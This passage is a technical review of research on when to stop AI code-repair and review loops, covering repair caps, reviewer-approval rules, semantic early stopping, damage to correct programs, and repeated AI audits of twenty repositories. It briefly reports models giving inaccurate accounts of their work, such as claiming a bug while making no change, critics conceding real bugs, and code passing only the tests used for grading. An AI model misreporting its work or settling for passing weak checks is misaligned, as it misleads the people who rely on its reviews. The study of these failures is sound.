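For tasks with an executable check, these experiments support a starting cap of two to four repairs. Allowing that many adds little expense on tasks that finish early. SAFEdit, which edits existing code, allowed three iterations but used an average of 1.8, and repairs raised its success rate from 51.2% to 68.6%. The OpenMP translations show that some tasks justify a higher cap, so a team should run a sample of its own tasks for perhaps ten repairs and see where the gains level off. Most of the evidence comes from small, low-cost or older models. With newer models, the gains may level off sooner, or the models may solve harder tasks that need more repairs. The value of a completed task also affects whether another repair is worth its price.

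The cap limits attempts on tasks that keep failing, but it doesn't affect defects in code that has passed the tests. All these curves count completed tasks, not the defects a review finds. Suppose a program has five defects and the tests can detect two of them. Once the model fixes those two, the loop records a success and stops, even though three defects remain. The completion rate would be the same if those three defects didn't exist.

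In many of these experiments, the model received errors from the same tests that determined its score, so a pass showed only that the code satisfied those tests. Adnan and Kuhn cite earlier work in which model scores fell by about 20% to 30% after researchers added stricter tests to HumanEval. Much of the code that had passed the original tests was therefore wrong, and a repair loop using those tests would have accepted it on the first attempt.

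## Review loops that stop when the reviewer approves

Many outputs, such as design documents and essays, have no test that could end a repair loop, and a program's tests often miss the faults that a reviewer is there to catch. A team can instead run the loop until a reviewer model approves the work or reports no findings. If the reviewer is wrong, the loop can stop too early or keep editing work that was already correct.

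### A strict approval rule

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) proposes a demanding version of this rule. A main agent writes code or a plan, and a reviewer agent examines it. A critic agent then checks the review for false findings and missed bugs. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds, and the two continue until they agree or reach a limit of five exchanges. The main agent edits the work only after this discussion ends, and then a new review begins.

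The loop ends only if the first review lists no flaws and the critic agrees at once. If the reviewer approves but the critic objects, the loop runs another round, even if the reviewer then persuades the critic that the objection was mistaken and the final review lists no flaws. The rationale is that work is not ready if its approval took any discussion.

This strictness can prolong the review of correct work. Imbue's reviewer raised issues with 8 of 15 patches that already passed all their tests. If a reviewer objected to correct work that often in every round, the loop would need about 2.1 rounds on average to accept it, even if the critic agreed with every clean review and no edit damaged the work.

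Qiu and Gill tested the protocol with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three benchmarks. They compared it with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reviews. For SWE-PRBench the score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | No review | One reviewer | MARS | Adversarial Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (105 programming tasks) | 77% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
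| SWE-PRBench (review of 100 code changes) | – | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.457, later 0.533 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software issues) | 71.6% | – | 72.6% | 75.2% |

SWE-PRBench tests only the discussion between reviewer and critic, by comparing their findings with human reviewers' comments. The original protocol did worst on this benchmark. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful findings and added one more. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They changed the prompts so that the critic had to label each objection as backed by code or as only a concern, and the reviewer had to cite code before keeping or dropping a finding that was only in doubt. The score rose to 0.533, but they designed the change around failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller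 elsewhere.

On SWE-bench Verified, the protocol solved 18 more issues than the agent without review but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also caused some failures. In one, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately. The critic did not reject the question as out of scope, so the main agent added code that the issue did not require, and the patch failed the hidden tests.

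These experiments compare whole protocols, so they do not show how much the stopping rule contributed. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent could go through the outer loop at most twice for its plan and twice for its code, so some runs may have ended without meeting the rule.

### What an empty list of findings can mean

A review with no findings may mean that the work is correct, but it can also result from chance, the wording of the prompt or a failure in the review itself. In the Pillow experiment, each run reported little more than half of the locations that all ten runs together found, so a single review of faulty code can report nothing by chance.

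The prompt affects how readily a model objects. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. Models misjudged code more often when the prompt asked for explanations and fixes. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) attributes this to a bias towards assuming the code has defects when the model is asked to justify its answer and fix the code. Prompting the model to list what the code had to do and then check each item reduced the bias.

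Review loops normally need explanations and fixes, so they usually use the kind of prompt that produced more wrongful rejections. A team could ask for the verdict in a separate call that does not mention fixes, and request an explanation only if the verdict is negative. That would probably reduce wrongful rejections, though it might also let more faulty code through.

A loop that stops when the code stops changing can treat a failed review as approval. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models fix programs by quoting a passage and supplying its replacement. The program stayed the same if the model reported no bugs, but also if it misquoted the passage, so that the software could not find it, or replaced the passage with an identical one. In the last two cases the model had claimed to find a bug, but such a loop would still stop.

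An explicit verdict helps distinguish an approval from an incomplete review. Qiu and Gill required each review to end with a line that either approved the code or requested changes, and they stated in the prompt that any other ending was invalid. A review that breaks off halfway therefore cannot count as an approval. Teams should also treat timeouts, empty replies and unreadable output as if no review had taken place.

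### Losing track of defects between rounds

In a loop with several rounds, the reviewer also has to track which earlier defects are still open. MCR-Bench, the benchmark in *From Static to Dynamic*, tests this on 2,269 code changes from public GitHub projects, which went through an average of 3.8 rounds of human review. Each defect is labeled in every round as new, open, resolved or reopened. A model produced the labels three times, and the researchers kept only the tasks where all three versions agreed. Developers then checked those tasks by hand.

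Seven models had to find the defects and give their states. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1, at 0.551, with a recall of 63%, and Qwen3 Max had the lowest, at 0.357. The list contains only defects that human reviewers had raised, so these scores may be too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the best at naming the state of the defects it had found, with 80% correct, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for Qwen3 Max. In 38% of all the errors in state, the model confused a resolved defect with a new one, and in another 22% it confused an open defect with a new one.

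The decline in later rounds differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.650 in the second round to 0.518 in the ninth and 0.286 in the tenth, while GPT-5.2 went from 0.600 to 0.605 and then 0.500 in the same rounds. The last figures are unreliable, because about 85% of the tasks had only three to five rounds. Four of the seven models had identical scores in the tenth round, which suggests that very few tasks reached it.

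The causes of the errors matter more than the scores for deciding when to stop. Among the false findings, 32.5% were defects that the author had already fixed, and 27.8% were suggestions or speculation without a real defect. Both can keep a loop running after the work is done. Among the missed defects, 25.1% were still open when the model stopped tracking them. Another 15.2% were only partly fixed, but the model treated them as complete. In 6.5%, the model accepted the developer's word without checking the code. These three causes account for nearly half of the missed defects, and each could lead the model to approve code that still has a known defect.

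A written list of findings, kept outside the model, would guard against some of this. Each finding would stay open until a later check confirmed the fix or rejected the finding. The loop could not end while any finding remained open, even if the latest review did not mention it. The list would not help with defects that no review has reported.

### A run in which findings grew

*When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, by the security software vendor Contrast Security, describes a loop that failed in this way. An agent had to build a safer procedure for changing a user's email address, with a password check and a confirmation message. It built the procedure correctly but left in place an older function that could still change the address without any check. This is a single demonstration by a vendor, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

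The first review reported this as one blocking finding, meaning one that had to be fixed before release. The agent made the old function refuse every request that contained an email address. This broke other parts of the program, which routinely sent the whole user record, including the address. The agent repaired that in the next round, and four reviewers then reported the original fault again. After three rounds and about half an hour, the run reached its limit with 37 findings, seven of them blocking, and the fault was still there.

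The reviewers agreed on the fault but not on the fix. One wanted the function to reject the address, another wanted it to strip the address from the request, and a third wanted it to ignore the address. The agent received these fixes as separate items in one list. The growth in findings also overstates the growth in defects, because several reviewers reported the same fault.

Contrast Security recommends passing the work to a person if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. The company says, without giving figures, that most of its runs converge. It also says that a run that ends at its limit looks the same as one that has converged unless the software records the difference. The recommendation is easy to follow, but it will sometimes interrupt a loop that would have recovered. In Calboreanu's audit, the first three rounds found 15, 8 and 12 defects. If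 all of those had been blocking, the work would have gone to a person after the third round, although the ninth round found no defects.

### Stopping when the meaning stops changing

Another approach ignores the reviewer's verdict and measures how much each revision changes the text. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested it on a loop in which one agent writes an answer and another criticizes it. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers, represents each draft as a list of 384 values, so that drafts with similar meanings have similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the distance between two drafts depends on the angle between their arrows:

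d = 1 − cos(angle)

The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06, an angle of about 20 degrees. Requiring a second small distance, called the patience window, prevents a single minor revision from ending the loop. It also means the loop cannot stop before the third draft.

The full method adds a quality score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of four ratings by a judge model, including whether the answer is relevant and whether the source passages support it. Shrivastava says the loop stops when both the answer's meaning has settled and its quality has stopped rising. But in the published code, the loop stops when either condition is met or the critic approves, and it always ends by the sixth round.

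In one example, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances for the second, third and fourth drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth. The four drafts had quality scores of 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62, and one of the two drafts that the rule skipped scored 0.66.

The main test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require information from several passages. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts. The table compares the rules with always running six rounds, which gave an average quality score of 0.670.

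| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stable meaning | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| All signals together | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The critic never approved a draft early enough to save a round, so a loop that relied on approval alone would always have run to its limit. Stopping when the draft's meaning had stabilized used 38% fewer tokens with almost no change in the average score, though the scores varied too much to rule out a drop of more than 0.02. A fixed limit of three rounds saved more tokens. Combining all the signals took fewer rounds but more than doubled token use, because the judge had to score every draft.

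Keeping the first draft worked best of all the rules that a team could use in practice. Shrivastava points out that HotpotQA answers are short and one draft is often enough, so the result may not apply to longer documents. The experiment also used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as writer, critic and judge.

The last row overstates how much better the best draft is than the drafts selected by the rules, because picking the highest of several imperfect scores favours drafts that the judge happened to overrate. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would be about 0.115 above average by chance alone.

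The embedding distance compares a draft only with the one before it, so a stable draft can still be wrong. If the writer repeats the same wrong answer, the distance is zero. An important correction, such as adding "not" to a sentence or changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a program, may also hardly move the embedding. The distance is a reasonable way to detect that further rounds are wasting money, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is right.

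### Repairs that break correct programs

A loop that keeps editing can also make good work worse. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured how often this happens when only the model's own judgement guides the edits. They took 40 C++ programs for each of 20 competition problems, some correct and some not, and had a model repeatedly look for bugs and fix them. They showed the model only the current version, with no test results or record of earlier edits, and ran hidden tests on each version to check whether it was correct.

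They used two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, and two ways of editing. The model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one passage to fix the most important bug. The repair rate is the share of incorrect versions that became correct in the next round, and the damage rate is the share of correct versions that became incorrect. Programs that started correct also have a repair rate, because the model can break them and later fix them. The table gives the rates with the models' randomness switched off.

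| Model and edit | Repair, correct at start | Damage, correct at start | Repair, incorrect at start | Damage, incorrect at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, one passage | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Damage was more frequent than repair in every case except when Gemini rewrote whole files that were initially incorrect. With randomness switched on, whole-file edits changed the outcome much less often, but the damage rate was still at least as high as the repair rate. Replacing single passages did more harm than rewriting whole files. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep a file's logic consistent when it rewrites the whole file, whereas a change to one passage may need changes elsewhere.

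Many of the loops never settled. In one, Gemini changed the formula for a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, while explaining that the length should be `l - k + 1`. In the next round it changed the formula back, while criticizing `l - k + 1`. Without randomness or a memory of earlier edits, such a cycle continues forever. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final version worked depended on whether the round limit was odd or even.

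A team can detect an exact cycle by saving every version and stopping when one recurs. A rule that stops the review when the meaning no longer changes would probably end this loop too, since the two versions are nearly identical. Neither method identifies the correct version, so someone has to test both versions or work out the right answer.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguished programs it classified as faulty from those it classified as correct. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program was repaired. A reviewer can thus be made to approve everything without any change in the code, which is another reason to measure its errors before relying on its approval.

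### The share of correct programs after many rounds

A simple model shows what happens when each round both repairs and damages. Suppose that a round repairs 20% of the incorrect programs and breaks 5% of the correct ones. If c is the share of programs that are correct before the round, the share afterwards is:

0.95c + 0.20(1 − c)

The share of correct programs, c, stops changing when each round breaks as many programs as it repairs, so that 0.05c = 0.20(1 − c). This gives c = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. In general, with a repair rate r and a damage rate d, the steady state is r/(r + d). Each round multiplies the distance from the steady state by 1 − r − d, which is 0.75 here.

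| Rounds | Start at 90% correct | Start at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.3% |

The same reviewer therefore improves the weaker set and harms the stronger one. It is four times as likely to repair an incorrect program as to break a correct one, but the stronger set has nine correct programs for each incorrect one, so the reviewer breaks more programs than it repairs. Another round helps only while the share of correct programs is below the steady state. As coding models improve, more of their programs will be correct before any review, so a reviewer that used to help may start to do harm unless its damage rate also falls.

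Edits continue at the steady state. Among 1,000 programs, 800 would be correct, and each round would break 40 of them and repair 40 others. The overall score would not show these changes, and a team that waited for the reviewer to stop making them would wait indefinitely.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this equation for models that revise their own answers. They tested it with eight models on eight benchmarks, mostly question answering and reasoning, with one set of programming tasks. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. Accuracy always converged to the same final value when they varied the starting accuracy, as the equation implies. If a perfect check protects every correct answer, d is zero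 and the steady state is 100%.

The results of Wang-Lin and colleagues fit the equation less well. For Gemini's whole-file edits, the rates from initially correct programs imply a steady state of about 20%, while those from initially incorrect programs imply 58%. If the rates were constant, both groups would have the same steady state. Programs differ in how easy they are to repair or break, much as defects differ in how easy they are to find, so the equation is better for judging whether another round is likely to help than for forecasting the result of ten rounds.

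Even that judgement requires fairly precise estimates of the rates. Suppose a team runs one review round on 100 programs known to be correct, and the round breaks five of them. The 95% confidence interval for the damage rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the repair rate is exactly 20%, the steady-state share of correct programs could be anywhere from 64% to 93%, so the team could not tell whether another round would improve or harm a set that is already 85% correct.

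## Repeated AI audits of twenty code repositories

When a loop changes the code between reviews, later reviews find a mix of old and new defects. *PROBE*, the benchmark of 2,457 defects mentioned earlier, avoids this by leaving the code unchanged. The researchers had AI models audit the same 20 repositories, in one case ten times, and compared the findings with the defects that human maintainers later fixed. Even with that much data, they could not work out how many defects the code contained.

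### How the benchmark works

The repositories are active open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, with about 1.1 million lines of audited code in total. None has more than 200,000 lines, and all three languages prevent most memory errors, so the results may not apply to very large programs or to languages such as C. The researchers froze each project as it stood on 1 January 2025. They then built a list of defects from the maintainers' next 18 months of work, using AI models for most of the steps:

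1. From 13,254 changes, they picked out 4,296 that corrected the program's behaviour.
2. They split these into 4,763 separate defects.
3. They traced each defect back to the frozen code, which left 3,345.
4. An agent searched the project's history to check that the defect already existed on 1 January 2025, which left 2,501.
5. They merged duplicates, which left 2,457.

Some of these entries are wrong. An AI check of the whole list rejected 8.5% of them, and a human check of 100 entries rejected 12. The two checks agreed little better than chance on which entries were wrong, so the researchers kept every entry. If about a tenth are wrong, even a perfect reviewer would have a recall of about 90%.

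The researchers got far more findings when they split the repositories into small groups of files. They first asked agents to audit each repository in a single session, and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, reported 65 findings across all 20 repositories. They then split the files into 740 groups and gave each group to a separate session, with a summary of the project and extracts from related code. Luna reported about 2,774 findings per run this way, and the cost rose from $1 to $15. When an agent ends its own audit after about three findings per repository, there may therefore be many more to report.

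The instructions also encouraged long lists by requiring the agent to report every plausible defect, even speculative ones, and to leave filtering to a later check. A run through all 740 groups counts as one pass.

A filter first compared the findings with the list and discarded pairs with little in common, such as those with different lines and different wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged whether fixing one defect in a pair would also fix the other. On a test set with 67 true matches, the model found 97.6% of them on average, and 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct.

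### Low precision with mostly valid findings

The researchers tested ten models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the highest recall in a single run, 20.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest precision, 8.1%. Yet a panel of AI judges confirmed about 85% of the findings it could decide on.

One run by GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort shows how all three measures can hold at once.

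| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 415 listed defects found, out of 2,457 | 16.9% |
| Precision | about 447 findings that match the list, out of 6,675 | 6.7% |
| Validity rate | 92 findings confirmed, out of 97 decided in a sample | 95% |

The 447 findings match only 415 defects because several findings can describe the same defect. If 95% of the 6,675 findings are valid, about 6,300 describe real defects, and roughly 5,900 of those describe defects that the maintainers did not fix in the 18 months. These 5,900 findings lower precision but do not affect recall.

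The panel's validity rate is probably somewhat too high. The panel sampled 100 findings from each of nine models. Two AI judges tried to demonstrate each defect on realistic input, and if they disagreed, two others decided. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43, which gives a validity rate of 75% among the findings the researcher could decide. The panel and the researcher usually agreed, but in all nine cases where they reached opposite verdicts, the panel had accepted a finding that the researcher rejected. Validity varied between models, from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

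Recall varied even more between repositories. Averaged over the models, it was about 3% on sqlglot, a database query translator, and over 40% on liquidjs, a template engine. As with human inspections, average recall is a poor guide to how many defects remain.

### What the repeated runs added

The researchers ran Luna ten times at medium effort. The runs produced 27,737 findings, which merged into 7,472 distinct ones. On average, 57% of the findings in one run also appeared in any other given run. The first five runs found 5,689 of the distinct findings, and the next five added the other 1,783, about a quarter of the total.

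Luna's ten runs found similar numbers of defects but not the same ones, as in the Pillow experiment. Recall averaged 7.6% with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, so a team that looked only at the scores would not have noticed this variation.

Five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the listed defects, compared with an average of 15.9% for one run. This added about 265 listed defects, while the number of distinct findings rose from about 7,770 to 15,233. The new findings were less likely to be something the maintainers had fixed, with about 3.6 listed defects per 100 new distinct findings, compared with about 5.0 per 100 in one run.

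A rerun costs much more than the model's fee. Ten Luna runs cost about $150, but merging their findings took 180,287 comparisons by the AI judge and cost $1,007. Checking with the panel cost $0.86 per finding, so checking all 7,472 findings would cost about $6,400, and the runs would make up 2% of the total cost.

One run at higher effort may be better value than ten at medium effort. At its highest setting, Luna produced 6,636 findings in a single run for $131, nearly as many as the ten medium runs combined, with no need to merge results. That run's recall was 17.3%. The researchers ran most configurations once and repeated only Luna and Muse Spark, so it is unclear whether other models vary as much between runs.

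### A core of common findings and a pool of rare ones

The researchers described the reruns with a statistical model called the stable-beta process. Teh and Görür introduced it in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior* (2009), where they used it to model which words appear in which documents. In the audits, runs take the place of documents and findings replace words.

The process starts from an endless list of possible findings, true and false. Each has its own probability p of appearing in a run, and that probability stays the same from run to run. The number of possible findings with a probability near p is proportional to:

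p^(−1−σ) × (1 − p)^(c+σ−1)

The researchers estimated c = 0.254 and σ = 0.287 for Luna, giving exponents of about −1.29 and −0.46. The first factor becomes very large as p approaches 0, so there are unlimited findings that almost never appear. The second becomes large as p approaches 1, so a core of findings appears in nearly every run. A third parameter, α, is the average number of distinct findings per run, about 2,644.

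The stable-beta process allows any probability between 0 and 1, whereas the earlier example of easy and hard defects used only 0.8 and 0.02. With Luna's parameters, the process implies that about 2,950 of the 7,472 findings appeared in only one run. The number falls to about 310 in exactly seven runs and about the same in eight, then rises to about 555 in all ten.

Teh and Görür also give the chance that a known finding appears again. If m of the first n runs reported it, the chance that the next run does is:

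(m − σ) / (n + c)

After ten Luna runs, a finding that appeared in all ten has a 95% chance of appearing in the eleventh. The chance is 46% for a finding that appeared in five runs and 7% for a finding that appeared in one.

The expected number of new findings in run n + 1 is:

α × Γ(1 + c) × Γ(n + c + σ) / (Γ(n + 1 + c) × Γ(c + σ))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. It is easier to calculate the yields one run at a time. The first run is expected to produce α new findings, and each later figure is the previous one multiplied by (n − 1 + c + σ) / (n + c). For the second run, n = 1 and the multiplier is 0.541/1.254, or 0.43, so the expected yield is 2,644 × 0.43, or about 1,141. The multiplier rises towards 1 with each run, so the yield falls more and more slowly.

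| Run | Expected new findings | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,644 | 2,644 |
| 2 | 1,141 | 3,785 |
| 5 | 507 | 5,681 |
| 10 | 295 | 7,472 |
| 11 | 275 | 7,746 |
| 20 | 176 | 9,650 |
| 100 | 55 | 16,700 |

The totals for five and ten runs match what the researchers observed almost exactly, but this is not an independent test, because they used all ten runs to estimate the parameters. The figures after the tenth run are untested predictions. If they are right, it would take about 71 runs to double the number of findings from the first ten.

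The expected yield of the tenth run equals the expected number of singletons divided by ten, or 2,950/10 = 295. This is the Good-Turing estimate used in fuzzing, with each run as one observation. The stable-beta process also estimates how the yield will change over many more runs.

### How well the model fits

The researchers compared the stable-beta process with two models that assume a limited pool of findings. The simpler model gives every finding the same chance of appearing, as the simple yield curve does. Fitted to the ten Luna runs, it implies a pool of 7,577 findings, which would leave only 105 to find, although the last five runs had added 1,783. The other model lets the chance vary from one finding to another, but it also fitted badly.

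The stable-beta process was the only one of the three that a standard test of fit did not reject. Its p-value was well above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for Muse Spark (p = 0.36) but only slightly above it for Luna (p = 0.064).

Matching errors probably explain little of the long tail. If the judge misses a match between two reports of the same defect, a finding that appeared twice is counted as two singletons. The fitted process implies that about 1,110 findings appeared exactly twice. If the judge missed 2.4% of those matches, as it did in the test set, the errors would add only about 50 singletons to the 2,950.

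Work in genetics gives the predictions some support. *More for less* (Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues, 2019) used the same process to predict how many new genetic variants a follow-up study would find after a pilot study. On cancer and human genome data, the method did about as well as the best existing ones. The paper's results also give the expected chance variation. If Luna's parameters are correct, the eleventh run should produce between about 240 and 310 new findings in 95% of cases.

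The claim that the pool is unlimited is much less certain than these short-range predictions. If we remove every finding with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a run, the pool shrinks from infinity to about 54,000. The expected total after ten runs falls by only about 23, far less than its normal random variation, so ten runs cannot distinguish between the two pools. They are good evidence that many rare findings remain, but not that the pool is unlimited.

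### Requiring a finding to recur

If the supply of findings really is endless, most of the accumulated list must eventually be false, because a fixed body of code has a finite number of defects. Suppose it contains U real defects and the runs have produced K distinct findings, where K is larger than U. At most U of those findings can be real, so the false share is at least:

1 − U/K

With 20,000 real defects and 25,000 distinct findings, at least 20% of the findings would be false. The researchers could not calculate this share for their own runs because they had no upper limit for U, the number of real defects. The formula applies only to the merged list of findings. A single run's findings can still be mostly valid after many earlier runs, because it can keep reporting the same real defects.

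A team can shorten the list by keeping only findings that appear in several runs. If it makes five runs and keeps findings that appear in at least two, a finding with a 90% chance of appearing in each run is almost always kept, while one with a 5% chance is kept about 2% of the time. The threshold should be a share of the runs, such as half, because if it stays at two, more rare findings will be kept as the team makes more runs.

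The benefit for Luna was modest. Findings that appeared in all ten runs had a precision of 10.5%, compared with 7.0% for an average single run. If there were about 555 such findings, as the fitted process implies, about 58 matched the list, compared with about 194 in an average single run. The filter therefore discarded most of the defects that maintainers went on to fix.

The researchers measured recurrence's effect on precision but not on validity. The filter may remove many false findings, but a model can make the same mistake every time, and that mistake would pass. Rare findings can be real defects, so a team with enough time to check them should use recurrence only to decide what to check first.

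### Why nobody could estimate the total

The researchers also tried to estimate how many of the original defects maintainers would eventually fix. They used the timing of 2,445 fixes in the 17 repositories with at least 25 listed defects. If the maintainers were running out of old defects, fixes should have become less frequent. To allow for busy and quiet months, the researchers measured time by the number of bug-fixing changes.

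They fitted three curves. The exponential curve assumes that every unfixed defect has the same, constant chance of being fixed by the next bug-fixing change. The Weibull curve lets that chance rise or fall over time. The lognormal curve allows a much longer tail of late fixes. Each estimate of the total is the number of fixes observed divided by the share of all fixes that the curve places within the 18 months.

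As a check, the researchers fitted each curve to the first half of the fixing work and used it to predict the number of fixes in the second half. The actual number was 1,049.

| Curve | Predicted fixes in second half | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Fixed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

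The two curves give similar forecasts for the next five years but very different eventual totals. The 18 months covered about 19% of all the fixes that will ever happen if the exponential curve is right, and 0.3% if the lognormal curve is right. The data cannot show which is right, because the curves differ almost entirely in fixes that have not happened yet.

Choosing the best-fitting curve does not settle the total. The lognormal curve came closest in the check, but its total implies one defect per 1.5 lines of code, which is hardly believable, though the timing of the fixes does not rule it out. A curve that stopped at the end of the 18 months would fit equally well and imply no further fixes. The researchers conclude that 2,445 is a lower limit and that the data provide no finite upper limit. None of these totals includes defects that nobody will ever fix.

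The AI reruns do not establish the missing limit on total findings. Capture-recapture, based on the overlap between two Luna runs, gives an estimate of about 4,600 findings in total, but this is an underestimate, like the one for Pillow. Under the stable-beta process, the total has no limit. A team auditing these repositories could therefore estimate how many findings its next run would add, but it could not justify a rule that stops when few defects remain.

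### Valid defects and defects worth fixing

Even a reliable total would depend on what counts as a defect. The researchers detected no difference in how often agents found defects that maintainers fixed earlier or later in the 18 months. Assuming this would continue, they estimated that 21% to 27% of the agents' findings would match something maintainers fixed within ten years. Since about 85% of the findings are valid, more than two thirds of the valid ones would still be unfixed after a decade at the current pace.

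The defect count for a single run therefore depends heavily on how a defect is defined. For the GPT-5.6 Sol run described above, the count is about 450 if a defect is something that maintainers fixed within 18 months, roughly 1,300 to 1,700 if the limit is ten years, and about 6,300 if any valid fault is included.

Maintainers may leave an important defect unfixed because they don't know about it or lack the time. The researchers argue that if time were the only obstacle, fixed and unfixed defects would be of the same types, but they found clear differences. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of agents' findings but 9.9% of maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle one supported kind of input made up 7.7% of findings and 18.0% of fixes. Maintainers also fixed more defects that appear only in a particular environment or when someone inspects the output.

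These differences show that agents and maintainers find different defects, but they don't show that maintainers would reject the agents' findings. Maintainers often learn of defects from users, while the agents mostly read code. The researchers define a bug as something a maintainer would fix if shown the defect and given a ready solution. Many of the unfixed findings might be bugs by that definition, but nobody showed them to the maintainers.

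Two of the four researchers also work for LogicStar, which advertises its own bug finder as better than Claude Code at finding important bugs (LogicStar, 2026). The claim that general coding agents find the wrong defects would help sell that product, though this conflict of interest does not make the results wrong.

More runs of the same model are unlikely to find the rest of the defects that maintainers fixed. Even among defects of the same type, Luna's runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Other models found only 5% of the listed defects that none of nine Luna runs had found.

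A team needs to decide which defects it would fix before it sets a threshold for stopping. Suppose it will stop when a run finds fewer than 50 new defects. Luna's eleventh run should produce about 275 new findings. If the team counts every real defect, Luna's validity rate of 89% gives about 245, and the team would continue. If it counts only defects that maintainers fixed within 18 months, Luna's precision of 7% gives about 19, and the team would stop. Both counts are probably too high, because findings that first appear in late runs tend to be rare ones, which match the maintainers' fixes less often.

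## Changing the reviewer and testing it with planted defects

When successive review passes find fewer defects, there may be few left, or the reviewer may have found most of those it can detect. The counts can look the same in both cases, so a team needs information from outside that reviewer's passes. It can bring in a different reviewer, or plant defects in the code and count how many the original reviewer finds.

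### Combining several reviews

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests (GitHub's name for merge requests). They compared the findings with the changes that human reviewers had asked for, and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 16.9% and a recall of 13.9%, for an F1 of 15.25%. Zeng and colleagues then ran ten reviews of each pull request and had the model merge them into one, leaving out findings that seemed wrong. F1 rose to 21.91%, a relative increase of 43.67%. Recall more than doubled, to 30.4%, but precision, calculated from F1 and recall, stayed at about 17%. The merged reviews therefore contained about twice as many findings that matched nothing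 on the list.

This gain came from rerunning one model, and five reviews produced most of it. *PROBE* also found that pooling reruns raises recall. To show that switching models helps more than rerunning the same one, an experiment has to compare the two.

In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (2026), eight model versions from five providers reviewed 18 artifacts from one software team. People confirmed 154 defects, 87 of which only one model had reported. Adding a second provider raised coverage from 33.6% to 57.1% of the defects. The paper is self-published, covers a single organization and could not establish whether repeated passes by one model vary, so rerunning the same model might have produced some of the same gain. The 33.6% starting figure is also puzzling, because a typical model found about half of the defects. If some providers reviewed only some of the artifacts,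 part of the gain may have come from artifacts the first provider had not reviewed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model, using 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors, which Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a statistically significant difference. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, scored no higher than Claude. The Claude results are less certain than the others because Song had no raw output to check them against.

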